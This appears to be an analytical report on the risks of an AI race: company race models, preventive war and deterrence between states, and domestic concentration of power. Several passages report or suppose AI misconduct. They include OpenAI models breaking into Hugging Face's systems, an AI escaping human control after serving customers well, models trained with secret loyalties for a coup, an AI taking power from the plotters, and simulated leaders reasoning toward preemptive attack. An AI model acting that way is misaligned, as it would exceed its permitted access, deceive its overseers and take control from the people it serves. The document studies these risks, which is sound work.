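| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

More information is dangerous because teams can use it to judge when a risk is worth taking. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind does the same to stay ahead. When everyone's skill is public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. If e is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.3, and it accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

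The one exception is that adding teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a lot. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. But AI companies publish benchmark scores and sell models that their rivals can test, so they are probably closer to the case where everyone's skill is public.

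### Would a large enough danger stop the race?

The usual explanation for why companies would keep racing to build AGI, even if it might kill everyone, is that they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that this is no longer true once AGI is likely enough to kill everyone.

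Suppose winning is worth 10, losing to a rival is worth −10, doom is worth −90, and p is the probability that the winner loses control of its AI. If the rival pauses, racing is worth 10(1 − p) − 90p and pausing is worth 0. Racing is then the better choice only if p is below 10%. More generally, the threshold is W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the size of the loss from doom.

If p is 20%, neither company wants to race while the other pauses. But if one races, the other should race too, since racing is then worth −18 on average and pausing −26. This is a stag hunt, a game in which each side prefers to cooperate if it can trust the other to do the same. Companies therefore have a reason to verify a mutual pause, but no reason to pause alone.

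Trust gets harder with more companies. If each of five companies is 90% likely to keep its word, independently of the others, the chance that all four of a company's rivals keep theirs is only 66%. The result also depends on what company leaders want. One reader of the essay points out that winning could mean living almost indefinitely. If a leader thinks winning would be as good as doom would be bad, they can expect to gain from racing alone unless p is above 50%.

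In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that making the catastrophe worse does not deter companies from racing at all. In the example, a company whose rival is racing does 8 points better by racing than by pausing. Lowering the payoff for catastrophe from −90 to −900 leaves the difference at 8, because catastrophe harms the company equally whether it races or not.

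Tan compares the value at which a company deploys AGI to beat a rival with the value at which deployment is worthwhile once the company counts the risk of ruin. If the second company to deploy gets nothing, these are

value that triggers deployment = I/π

value that makes deployment worthwhile = (I + (1 − π)D)/π

where I is the cost of deployment, π is the probability that the AGI is safe, and D is the cost of ruin. With I at 10, π at 0.5 and D at 100, a company deploys once AGI is worth 20, although deployment makes sense only above 120. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region". If D rises to 1,000, the range extends to 1,020, but the trigger stays at 20.

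This gets worse when a company believes it is more careful than its rivals. Suppose a company thinks its own AGI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 50% chance. With D at 100, deploying first appears to prevent 10 points of expected harm, which equals the deployment cost. The company would then deploy even if AGI had no commercial value. If each company believes its own AGI is safer, at least one of them is wrong.

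Tan and the essay on the prisoner's dilemma agree about what to do when a rival is about to deploy, but disagree about whether that situation is inevitable. Tan assumes the race is already under way, so waiting means letting someone else win. The essay also covers the case where everyone waits, as does an earlier RAND model of rivalry between states. Tan's result is therefore a good reason to think a late, one-sided pause would fail, but not that companies could never agree to stop earlier.

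### What companies have done

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This closely matches the race model of Armstrong and colleagues when everyone's skill is public, because the leader can take safety precautions only in proportion to its lead. The change could also make the whole race faster, because in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals should slow down if one firm credibly promises to do so, and this company has withdrawn its promise. But a company could always rewrite a voluntary policy, and rivals may never have relied on this one.

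In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus, Zvi finds that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic plans to use AI to build better AI and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. It also warns in the prospectus that this could make its models improve faster than its safety work. This warning describes a trade-off at the centre of its business, although companies also list many unlikely dangers in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits.

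Companies sometimes give up speed. Anthropic delayed training a powerful model because of security concerns, and OpenAI withdrew its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to meet safety standards. These decisions are consistent with the race models, none of which requires companies to always choose speed. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, for example, firms spend on safety, but less than they would without rivals.

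The OpenAI case is harder to reconcile with Tan's prediction that smaller disasters won't slow the race, because it followed several incidents involving the company's own models. But releasing an unreliable model could also have driven customers away. None of these cases clearly shows a company accepting a long delay to avoid a danger mainly to outsiders while its rivals carry on and its customers wouldn't notice the difference, which would be a clearer test of the prediction.

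### Companies with more to lose

A rich company might be more careful than a poor one because it has more to lose. Anthropic is seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion. At that valuation, an accident that destroyed a tenth of the company's value would cost its owners $140 billion. A start-up with almost no assets could take risks much more freely.

Customers and insurers could add to the pressure. Anthropic's five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue, so a serious security failure that drove away even two of them would hurt the company. An insurer could charge careless companies more, or insist on inspecting their safeguards before covering them.

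Existing profits could also make a mutual pause more attractive. Suppose, in the stag hunt example, that each company can keep selling its current models during a pause, and that these sales are worth 4. Racing alone is then the better choice only if p is below 6%, instead of 10%. But a company that has signed long contracts for computing power may find a pause less attractive, because it would have to keep paying for chips it ordered partly to train new models.

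These pressures work best for accidents that are small enough for the victims to sue and the company to pay. If a company worth $1.4 trillion causes $14 trillion of damage, its owners can lose at most a tenth of that. After human extinction, there would be no courts, customers or insurers to penalise the company. Investors are also paying for more than existing revenue. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that OpenAI's $300 billion valuation was about 75 times its last annual revenue. Its latest valuation, $1.25 trillion, is still about 25 times its annualised revenue. A company that protected its current sales but fell behind its competitors could therefore lose much of its value.

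Customers may penalize an AI company more reliably for falling behind its rivals than for building dangerous models. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from more than 140% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third, and Zvi attributes this partly to its models being weaker than its rivals'. The slowdown is weak evidence, because growth of 140% in a quarter was bound to slow.

Tan still thinks liability could help with extreme risks. A company can't know in advance whether an unsafe AI will cause a small accident or a catastrophe, so the precautions it takes for fear of lawsuits over small accidents may also prevent catastrophes. This argument is persuasive if the same flaw could cause either, but much less so if the danger comes from an AI that serves customers well until it has a chance to escape human control.

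If companies shared the value of AGI, each would lose less by coming second. In the example with a deployment cost of 10, a 50% chance of safety and a ruin cost of 100, Tan's suicide region disappears if the company that comes second receives about 45% of AGI's value. Existing business ties provide much less than that. Anthropic's payments to SpaceXAI give a competitor a stake in Anthropic's success, but they also help that competitor pay for its own models.

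### Effects before and at AGI

In the race models, the catastrophe happens when someone finishes building AGI, so the models mostly concern the risk at that point. Revenue earned earlier affects that risk by changing how many companies are still in the race, how much each can spend, and how far ahead the leader is. If the revenue makes AGI arrive sooner, it may also reduce the risk before AGI, because there would be less time for something else to go wrong.

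Competition for today's customers has a more direct effect on the risk before AGI. A company that fears losing a large contract may release a powerful hacking or biology tool before anyone has tested it properly. Liability, customers and insurers can discourage such releases when the likely result is a smaller disaster, but they offer much less protection against an engineered pandemic that could kill nearly everyone.

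Some of the safety practices that companies develop while selling AI should remain useful for AGI. A bank that lets AI agents move money needs reliable access controls and a way to stop an agent quickly, and both could help contain a more capable system. But banks will pay mainly to prevent failures that cost them money. They have little reason to pay for tests of whether an agent would try to take control in a situation that never arises at a bank.

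## Shifts of power between states

Governments compete over AI for some of the same reasons as companies, but governments can also go to war. An economic transformation would probably reach some countries years before others. A government that expects its rival to become much stronger may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

### Why a rising rival can cause a war

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments that agree on how a war would probably end should usually be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell explained why a change in relative power can prevent such a settlement. The rising state would promise not to exploit its strength later, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it is strong. The declining state knows this and may attack before the other grows stronger,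 even though both would be better off if the promise could be enforced.

Suppose two states dispute an oil field that earns 1 unit a year, and a war would permanently settle who owns it. The income from all later years is worth 10 units today, so the field is worth 11 in total. One state is declining, with a 50% chance of winning a war now but an expected chance of only 20% from next year.

For the declining state, fighting now is worth half of 11, or 5.5, minus the cost of war. To keep the peace, the rising state can offer all of this year's income, which is worth 1. From next year, it has no reason to offer more than the declining state could win by force, which is 20% of 10, or 2. Peace is therefore worth at most 3 to the declining state, so it will fight if war costs it less than 2.5.

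If its chance of winning falls only to 45%, peace is worth up to 1 + 4.5 = 5.5. That equals the value of fighting before subtracting any costs, so the state never gains by fighting.

The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. If the declining state's chance of winning a war falls from 50% to 20% in six yearly steps of 5 points, it gains nothing by fighting in any of those years. The rising state may have to hand over most of the income for six years, but it can always offer enough to make up for the other's next small loss of strength. If both states grow at the same rate, growth gives neither a new reason to fight.

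### Evidence from industrialisation

Industrialisation has shifted power between states many times, with and without war. In 1914, German generals feared that Russia's railways and army reforms would make it unbeatable within about three years, and many historians count this fear among the causes of the First World War. Karl Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. His paper appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection on AI and war commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House.

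But the American economy overtook Britain's in the late nineteenth century without a war between them. The United States was also the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and it did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly.

In *Destined for War* (2017), the political scientist Graham Allison counts sixteen cases in five centuries in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve ended in war. That 75% rate is a poor estimate of the chance of a war over AI, because Allison used his own judgement to choose the cases, the same few European powers appear repeatedly, and both cases since 1945 stayed peaceful. A better test would also include rivals whose relative strength hardly changed, to see how often they fought. Industrial power usually shifted over decades, so there are few precedents for a large shift within two or three years.

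### How quickly AI could shift power

A crude calculation shows how large a shift in power might be. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and each one's chance of winning a war equals its share of their combined output. One keeps growing at 2% a year while AI speeds up the other's growth. In the last row, the second country gets a new weapon instead of faster growth.

| What changes | Fall in the slower country's chance of winning in the first year | War pays if it costs less than |
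|---|---|---|
| Rival grows 6% a year | 1 point | Never pays |
| Rival grows 15% a year | 3 points | Never pays |
| Rival grows 30% a year | 6 points | 0.1 |
| Rival gains a decisive weapon | 30 points | 2.5 |

Even growth of 30% a year, the highest threshold for a transformation, would make war worthwhile only if the war cost less than about a tenth of one year's disputed income. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion without calculating a figure. They think other states could probably keep up militarily by developing and adopting AI themselves if it spread gradually, as the technologies of the industrial revolution did.

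Military strength can change much faster than output, though. In his paper for the RAND volume, Fearon notes that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. But he guesses that AI would favour defenders overall, because attackers have to cross open ground, where better surveillance exposes them. He also expects delays, because a country would have to build factories and train troops before it could use a weapon designed by AI.

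Automated weapons could also start a war without any shift of power. Two sides' systems might react to each other so quickly that they cause great damage before anyone understands what is happening. Miles Brundage compares this danger to the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010.

### Nuclear deterrence

Economic size matters much less between nuclear powers. North Korea has 2% of China's population and 7% of the United States', but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome may win even if it is poorer.

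An AI boom would therefore not by itself allow one nuclear power to conquer another. AI would also have to enable either a first strike that destroyed all of the rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks neither is likely. In a first strike, the attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, bombers, mobile launchers and hidden stores at almost the same time, without being able to test the whole operation beforehand. If the rival has 100 weapons and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is only 37%, and a single surviving weapon could destroy a city.

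The rival could also respond by building decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, or smuggling weapons into the attacker's country. If AI made submarines easy to find at sea, the United States and Russia could move some of theirs to Lake Superior and Lake Baikal.

These responses take time. Fearon accepts that AI could make a first strike against today's forces more likely to succeed, and that the resulting arms race could be dangerous even if it restored deterrence. He worries less about a planned attack than about a severe crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe, so a false rumour that AI can locate every submarine could be as dangerous as the real capability.

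Katzke and Futerman consider what would follow if superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, did threaten nuclear deterrence. A rival might attack data centres and chip factories before the system was finished. The rival would risk nuclear retaliation, but might hope to keep the war limited by using cyberattacks or conventional missiles. Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, because people who want the United States to race usually assume this too.

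*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that states would start such a war. Leaders with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, and cyberattacks may not be enough to stop its development. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. If so, the most dangerous time before AGI may come when AI research starts to accelerate, rather than when economic growth does.

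A war could raise the risk of catastrophe when AGI arrives, even if the world had recovered from the war by then, because it could end cooperation on safety and drive both governments to develop AI in secret. But the war could also delay AGI for years by destroying chip factories, which might give safety researchers more time.

### Would faster development be safer?

Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND volume that the main danger is a long period before AGI when governments can't tell how capable one another's systems are. She thinks full AGI may be 15 to 30 years away. Her argument builds on the security dilemma, described by the political scientist Robert Jervis, in which one state's defensive preparations look threatening to another that is unsure of its intentions. The United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises under this kind of uncertainty between 1945 and 1962. The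 uncertainty could be worse with AI, because code and data are much harder to count than missiles.

This period would be shorter if AGI arrived sooner and governments could follow its progress. Kreps envisions them doing this through published test results and information about how much computing power each side uses, rather than full access to each other's models. She also hopes AGI would help prevent crises. For example, rivals could use it to simulate how each would react to a blockade and notice a misunderstanding before it led to war.

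Much of the benefit here seems to come from openness rather than speed, since a fast race in secret would leave governments just as uncertain and give them less time to learn. Kreps recognises that openness may be hard to achieve, because a state that reveals its progress could fall behind one that does not.

War can also start without uncertainty. In the oil field example, the declining state attacks even though both states know the odds exactly, so better information would not prevent the war. A faster shift would increase the danger, because a fall of 30 points is harmless over six years but can lead to war if it happens in one. Faster development could therefore reduce the risk of misunderstanding while increasing the risk of a preventive attack.

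Brundage thinks the speed of these shifts is itself the problem. The Cold War powers took years to develop ideas such as mutually assured destruction and to set up regular contact between their militaries, but the balance between AI developers can change within weeks or months. He also expects governments, like the companies in the race models, to neglect safety when they are rushed.

Part of this disagreement is about timing. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027, computers will do almost every valuable task done on a computer better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, the long period of uncertainty that Kreps fears will not occur, and hurrying would gain little. Her argument is much stronger if AGI would otherwise take another twenty years.

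Some evidence weighs against relying on AI to calm a crisis. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had language models play the leaders of rival states in simulated nuclear crises. In every game about a shift of power, the models reasoned that they had to act before the balance turned against them. The scenarios encouraged this, since in at least one, the models were told that the opportunity might not come again, and the results are weak evidence of how human leaders would behave. Still, a government that asked a similar system for advice might be given an argument for attacking.

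### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, propose using the threat of attack to prevent a race to superintelligence. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first through covert action or cyberattacks and, if those fail, by striking its data centres. This expectation would deter each state from trying.

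The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect. Mueller points out that a few warheads can do so much harm that nuclear powers cannot avoid being vulnerable. The American AI industry, however, is large, has many duplicate facilities and belongs to several companies, so making it vulnerable enough to reassure China would be physically and politically difficult. If sabotage would delay a project by only a few months, the threat of it may not deter anyone.

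A government that can't tell who sabotaged its data centre can't credibly threaten to retaliate, which may tempt its rivals to attack it. Sabotage meant to prevent a war could also start one if the government blames the wrong country.

It is also unclear what should trigger an attack, because outsiders struggle to measure progress toward AGI. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that one state mistakes an ordinary commercial project for a bid for dominance. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 40%. An attack made by mistake could do great harm during an economic transformation, when the targeted data centres might also serve banks, hospitals and factories.

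Mueller writes that a state can also discourage an attack by protecting its AI industry with better defences and spare facilities, threatening to retaliate, or offering its rival something that makes peace more attractive. These methods can conflict, since a state that reassures its rival by staying vulnerable can't also be well protected. Spare facilities and better ways of identifying attackers seem worth having regardless, because they don't threaten anyone. China might also decide that an attack isn't worthwhile if it expects to copy American advances quickly and use them better than the United States does.

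### Trust and verification

Katzke and Futerman argue that states face a trust problem like the stag hunt between AI companies, because a race to superintelligence risks war, loss of control and a dangerous concentration of power within the states themselves.

How much a state must trust its rival before holding back depends on the stakes. Suppose a state values mutual restraint at 0, racing alone at −2, racing against a rival at −6, and holding back while the rival races at −10. It should hold back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will do the same. Inspections that raised each state's confidence from 50% to 80% could then end the race, even if relations between them did not improve.

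Researchers disagree about whether inspections can do this. Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence would be easier to verify because it would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. In the RAND volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are almost indistinguishable and closely integrated, so inspectors would need to see so much that they might expose commercial secrets and military weaknesses.

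Their objection is probably stronger for AI before AGI. A model that plans deliveries for a supermarket could also plan them for an army. Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose that leading states and companies agree to make military systems recognisable, for example by using distinct hardware. Brundage is more hopeful about counting advanced chips, because few companies make them and large data centres are hard to hide. But even an exact count would not show what the chips were doing, so he suggests asking each side to account for most of its computing power.

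Verifying restraint while both sides are building AI does not solve the original problem of what the winner will do later. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines whether the United States could credibly promise not to exploit a decisive lead. Such a promise would be very difficult to make credible if rivals were confident that the lead was coming and that the United States would use it against them. If they were less sure, even imperfect assurances might be enough to keep them from attacking.

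### US–China talks

In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that China's commerce ministry called the meeting the countries' first dialogue on AI, although officials had discussed AI in Geneva in 2024. Bessent said the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. President Trump was still publicly rejecting international control of AI.

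After Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Washington that week, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical, but the American one refers to "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The next exchange was due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

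On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

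This seems broader than Xi's November 2024 understanding with President Biden, which covered control of nuclear weapons. But no written statement from the meeting includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds might count as "involved". Xi himself publicly called for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

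The incident channel could be useful sooner. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If AI agents did the same to a Chinese bank without orders, Beijing might mistake it for an American attack, and a quick explanation through the channel could prevent retaliation. The channel addresses the misunderstandings that worry Kreps, but it doesn't make either country's promises about the future more credible.

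The two governments are competing over how large the gap in AI will become. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, and China threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Trade and shared gains

Trade gives both countries a reason to avoid war, because fighting would probably end it. In the oil field example, a war that costs the declining state 1 is worth fighting, since the limit is 2.5. Suppose that peace brings it 0.2 a year from trade with its rival. Losing that trade for good would cost another 0.2 × 11 = 2.2, raising the total cost to 3.2, which is above the limit, so war would no longer be worth fighting.

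This seems to affect how the two governments behave. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes both leaders as determined to avoid a confrontation that would hurt their own economies. The newspaper's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that they have agreed on a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods and extended their trade truce to 10 January 2027.

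But trade prevents war only if the declining state expects it to last. If the state expects its rival to cut off trade anyway, it has little trade to lose by fighting. The political scientist Dale Copeland therefore argues that expected trade matters more than current trade. Britain and Germany traded heavily before 1914 and still fought. AI could further weaken the incentive to keep the peace if automated factories let each country make at home what it now imports.

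The rising state could also share its gains from AI, preferably in a form that it can't take back. Chips delivered today leave the declining state stronger in later years, whereas a promise of money next year is no more credible than a promise of restraint. If the chips meant that the declining state's chance of winning fell to 45% instead of 20%, it would no longer have a reason to attack.

Mueller warns that sharing technology can also make a rival better at attacking. The United States withholds its most advanced chips from China, and Bessent argues that keeping the American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

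## Concentration of wealth and power within a country

AI may change who holds power within a country, even if it never leads to a war between countries. Governments need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, which gives ordinary people some influence over their rulers. AI could weaken that influence without anyone intending it.

The argument that this could end in catastrophe has several steps. AI replaces human labour, and labour's share of national income falls. Governments then depend less on workers and taxpayers, people lose the means of holding their rulers to account, and the loss becomes permanent. Any of these steps might not happen, and only some of them require AGI.

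| Link | What it needs | Does it need AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces labour | AI that does the work more cheaply, and laws that allow it | Not for much office work; probably for most work |
| Labour's share of income falls | Owners of AI keep much of the gain | Not for a moderate fall; probably for a fall to near zero |
| Governments depend less on people | Revenue from AI, and machines that replace soldiers and officials | Perhaps not for soldiers; probably for the rest |
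| People can't hold rulers to account | Elections, courts, strikes and protests all stop working | No, since democracies have failed without AI |
| The loss becomes permanent | No revolt, split among the rulers or foreign pressure ever reverses it | Probably |

### From wages to taxes

Labour's share of national income can fall while wages rise. Suppose national income is 100 and workers receive 60. If AI doubles national income and labour's share falls to 40%, workers receive 80. They are a third richer, but the owners of capital receive 120 instead of 40 and can outspend them on lobbying and political campaigns.

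Partial automation is enough to start this shift. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, model European economies in which every task receives an equal share of a sector's spending. When machines take over another 5% of the tasks, 5% of the sector's income moves from workers to the machines' owners. Wages still rise if investors supply as many machines as firms want at an unchanged price, but they fall if the stock of machines is fixed.

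Bottleneck tasks could prevent even the fall in labour's share. In the ten-task example, if companies sold AI at cost, nearly all income would go to people doing the five tasks that AI can't do, and average pay would quadruple. But this protection lasts only as long as the bottlenecks. Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI*, considers production that needs its inputs in fixed proportions. In that case, wages stay fairly stable while human labour is the scarce input, then fall to zero once AGI can fully replace it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a possible future in which wages rise at first and collapse shortly before automation is complete. Even a long rise in pay would therefore be weak evidence that wages will stay high.

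The government's sources of revenue change too. The next table uses invented tax rates of 40% on labour income and 20% on capital income.

| Labour's share of national income | Revenue as a share of national income | Part of revenue that comes from labour |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 32% | 75% |
| 40% | 28% | 57% |
| 10% | 22% | 18% |

In the last row, the government collects a smaller share of national income, but it may collect more money than ever if the economy has grown enough. Less than a fifth of that money comes from people's work.

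### What governments need from people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. They mention South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed about two generations later.

Rulers also need police to make arrests and soldiers to put down revolts, and these people can refuse. Officials can delay or leak orders. To do without them, a ruler would need dependable surveillance and autonomous weapons, but not a machine that can do every job. Rulers could therefore become less dependent on people's cooperation before AGI.

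People can lose economic importance without losing political power, though. Pensioners pay less tax than workers and can't go on strike, yet governments court them because they vote. If votes are enough, labour's share of income could fall a long way without harming democracy. A pessimist would reply that those votes count because human officials tally them and human soldiers would probably not help a president who ignored the result. The main question is whether elections would still bind a government that could replace those officials and soldiers with AI.

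### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if nobody seizes it or wants that outcome. A company whose managers approve every purchase may lose customers to one whose AI decides in seconds, so the managers stop approving purchases. A government may let AI draft its regulations to get them sooner, and eventually legislators cannot understand the law without AI's help. Each AI system might do exactly what its owner asks, so Kulveit and colleagues think making individual systems obedient would not solve the problem.

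Culture could drift in the same way. Harmful ideologies have so far been limited because one that destroyed its followers would die out with them. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology no matter how few believers survived.

One institution might correct another, but this can move the problem from one to the other. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs to AI, they come to depend on it for income just as it stops depending on them. Their safety then depends on the state continuing to care about them.

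Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but have little influence over a mostly automated economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities even as the economy booms.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in this scenario the feedback loops all make matters worse and society slides toward disaster without serious opposition. Industrialisation did provoke opposition, and Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, credits the threat of socialist revolution with leading the advanced economies to build welfare states.

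Jedlička's objection makes a smooth decline less likely, but resistance might still fail. Strikes worked because employers needed the strikers. Resistance could also be dangerous in itself. Jedlička expects that anticipation of AGI could cause a major social rupture before AGI exists, much as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank.

### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a much faster route, in which a small group seizes power on purpose. The group might be a head of government and a few advisers, some military officers, or the leaders of an AI company.

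Coups have always needed many helpers, any of whom might refuse or talk. Suppose each helper has an independent 1% chance of giving the plot away. With 500 helpers, the chance that the plot stays secret is less than 1%. If AI does most of the work and the plotters need only 20 helpers, that chance rises to 82%.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about AI systems that are loyal to a leader rather than to the law. The loyalty could be secret if a developer trained it into a model that the army later adopted. A few people might also have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons. Proposed defences include training models to refuse to help with coups, auditing them for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the same capabilities.

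A coup of this kind doesn't depend on the steps involving wages and taxes, so it could happen while nearly everyone still has a job. It requires AI that is extremely good at a few military and political tasks, which might arrive before AGI. But armed forces would first have to give machines real authority, and generals have reason to resist a change that could make them unnecessary.

The plotters might not keep the power they seized. They would have to put AI in charge of the security forces, with very few people to check on it. If the AI had aims of its own, the coup could leave the AI in power instead of the plotters.

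### The comparison with oil

A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxing its citizens. It gains little by building schools, because it doesn't need an educated population to tax. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that AI able to replace workers would give every government and large company similar incentives.

*The Intelligence Curse* is mainly about the world after AGI, and it predicts a curse worse than that of oil. Oil runs out, which gives governments a reason to develop other industries, whereas AI keeps improving. Oil states still need human soldiers and officials, whom AI could replace. One warning sign would be a change in where governments get their money. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil.

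Political scientists disagree about whether oil has this effect. Oil-rich countries are often autocracies, but some were autocracies before anyone found oil there. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore compared countries with their own past rather than with each other. They found no association between dependence on oil or minerals and the undermining of democracy. In the version published in 2011, they warn that earlier studies may have found a link because of lasting differences between countries that researchers can't observe directly.

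Andersen and Ross reply that the resource curse is real but recent. Before the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then captured those profits, and since about 1980 oil wealth has made it harder for autocracies to become democracies.

If Andersen and Ross are right, the outcome depends on who gets the money. If a country rents its AI from an American company, its government may be too poor to ignore its taxpayers, as the governments of oil producers were in the 1950s. But Carvalho warns that AI companies could punish a whole country by cutting off access to their systems, which would be like its entire workforce going on strike.

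*Crude Democracy*, a book by the political scientist Thad Dunning, argues that resource wealth can promote either autocracy or democracy. Oil makes control of the state more valuable, which encourages people to seize it. But oil revenue also lets a government pay for services without taxing the rich, who then have less reason to fear democracy. AI would probably do less to reduce that fear, because many of the rich would own the AI that the government wanted to tax.

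Oil states also differ widely in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person and were both very poor in the early 1970s. By 2010, child deaths had fallen from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers spend on welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt. *Position* (2026), a paper that advocates taxing AI use, wrongly lists Oman among the rentier states where most citizens live in abject poverty.

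The comparison is weakest for established democracies, because Andersen and Ross's finding is about autocracies that fail to become democratic. Drago and Laine themselves cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had a working democracy and a capable civil service long before it found oil.

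The evidence from oil could still understate the danger of AI. Oman's rulers had to take the threat of revolt seriously, but a ruler with automated surveillance and armed drones might not have to. Every oil state has needed human police and soldiers, so this difference can't be tested on past cases.

### When the loss is a catastrophe

Extreme inequality and a thirty-year dictatorship are grave harms, but people can recover from both. The loss of power becomes a catastrophe only if it is permanent and comparable in severity to extinction. For example, a small group might hold the world in a brutal dictatorship forever, or AI systems might leave no human with any influence over the future. Relative disempowerment is harder to classify because people might live very comfortably in it, but it still counts as a catastrophe here if the loss of human control is permanent.

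A dictatorship is likely to be permanent only if its chance of falling in any given year is very small. If that chance is 2%, the dictatorship has a 36% chance of lasting fifty years and less than a 2% chance of lasting two hundred. For a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, the yearly chance of falling would have to be about 0.01%, or 200 times smaller.

AI could remove some of the usual ways dictatorships end. Automated soldiers might never mutiny, and a system that kept enforcing a founder's instructions might prevent a succession struggle. But such a system would have to run the economy and maintain itself with little human help, so this route to a lasting dictatorship probably requires AGI. The regime would also have to outlast or control its foreign rivals.

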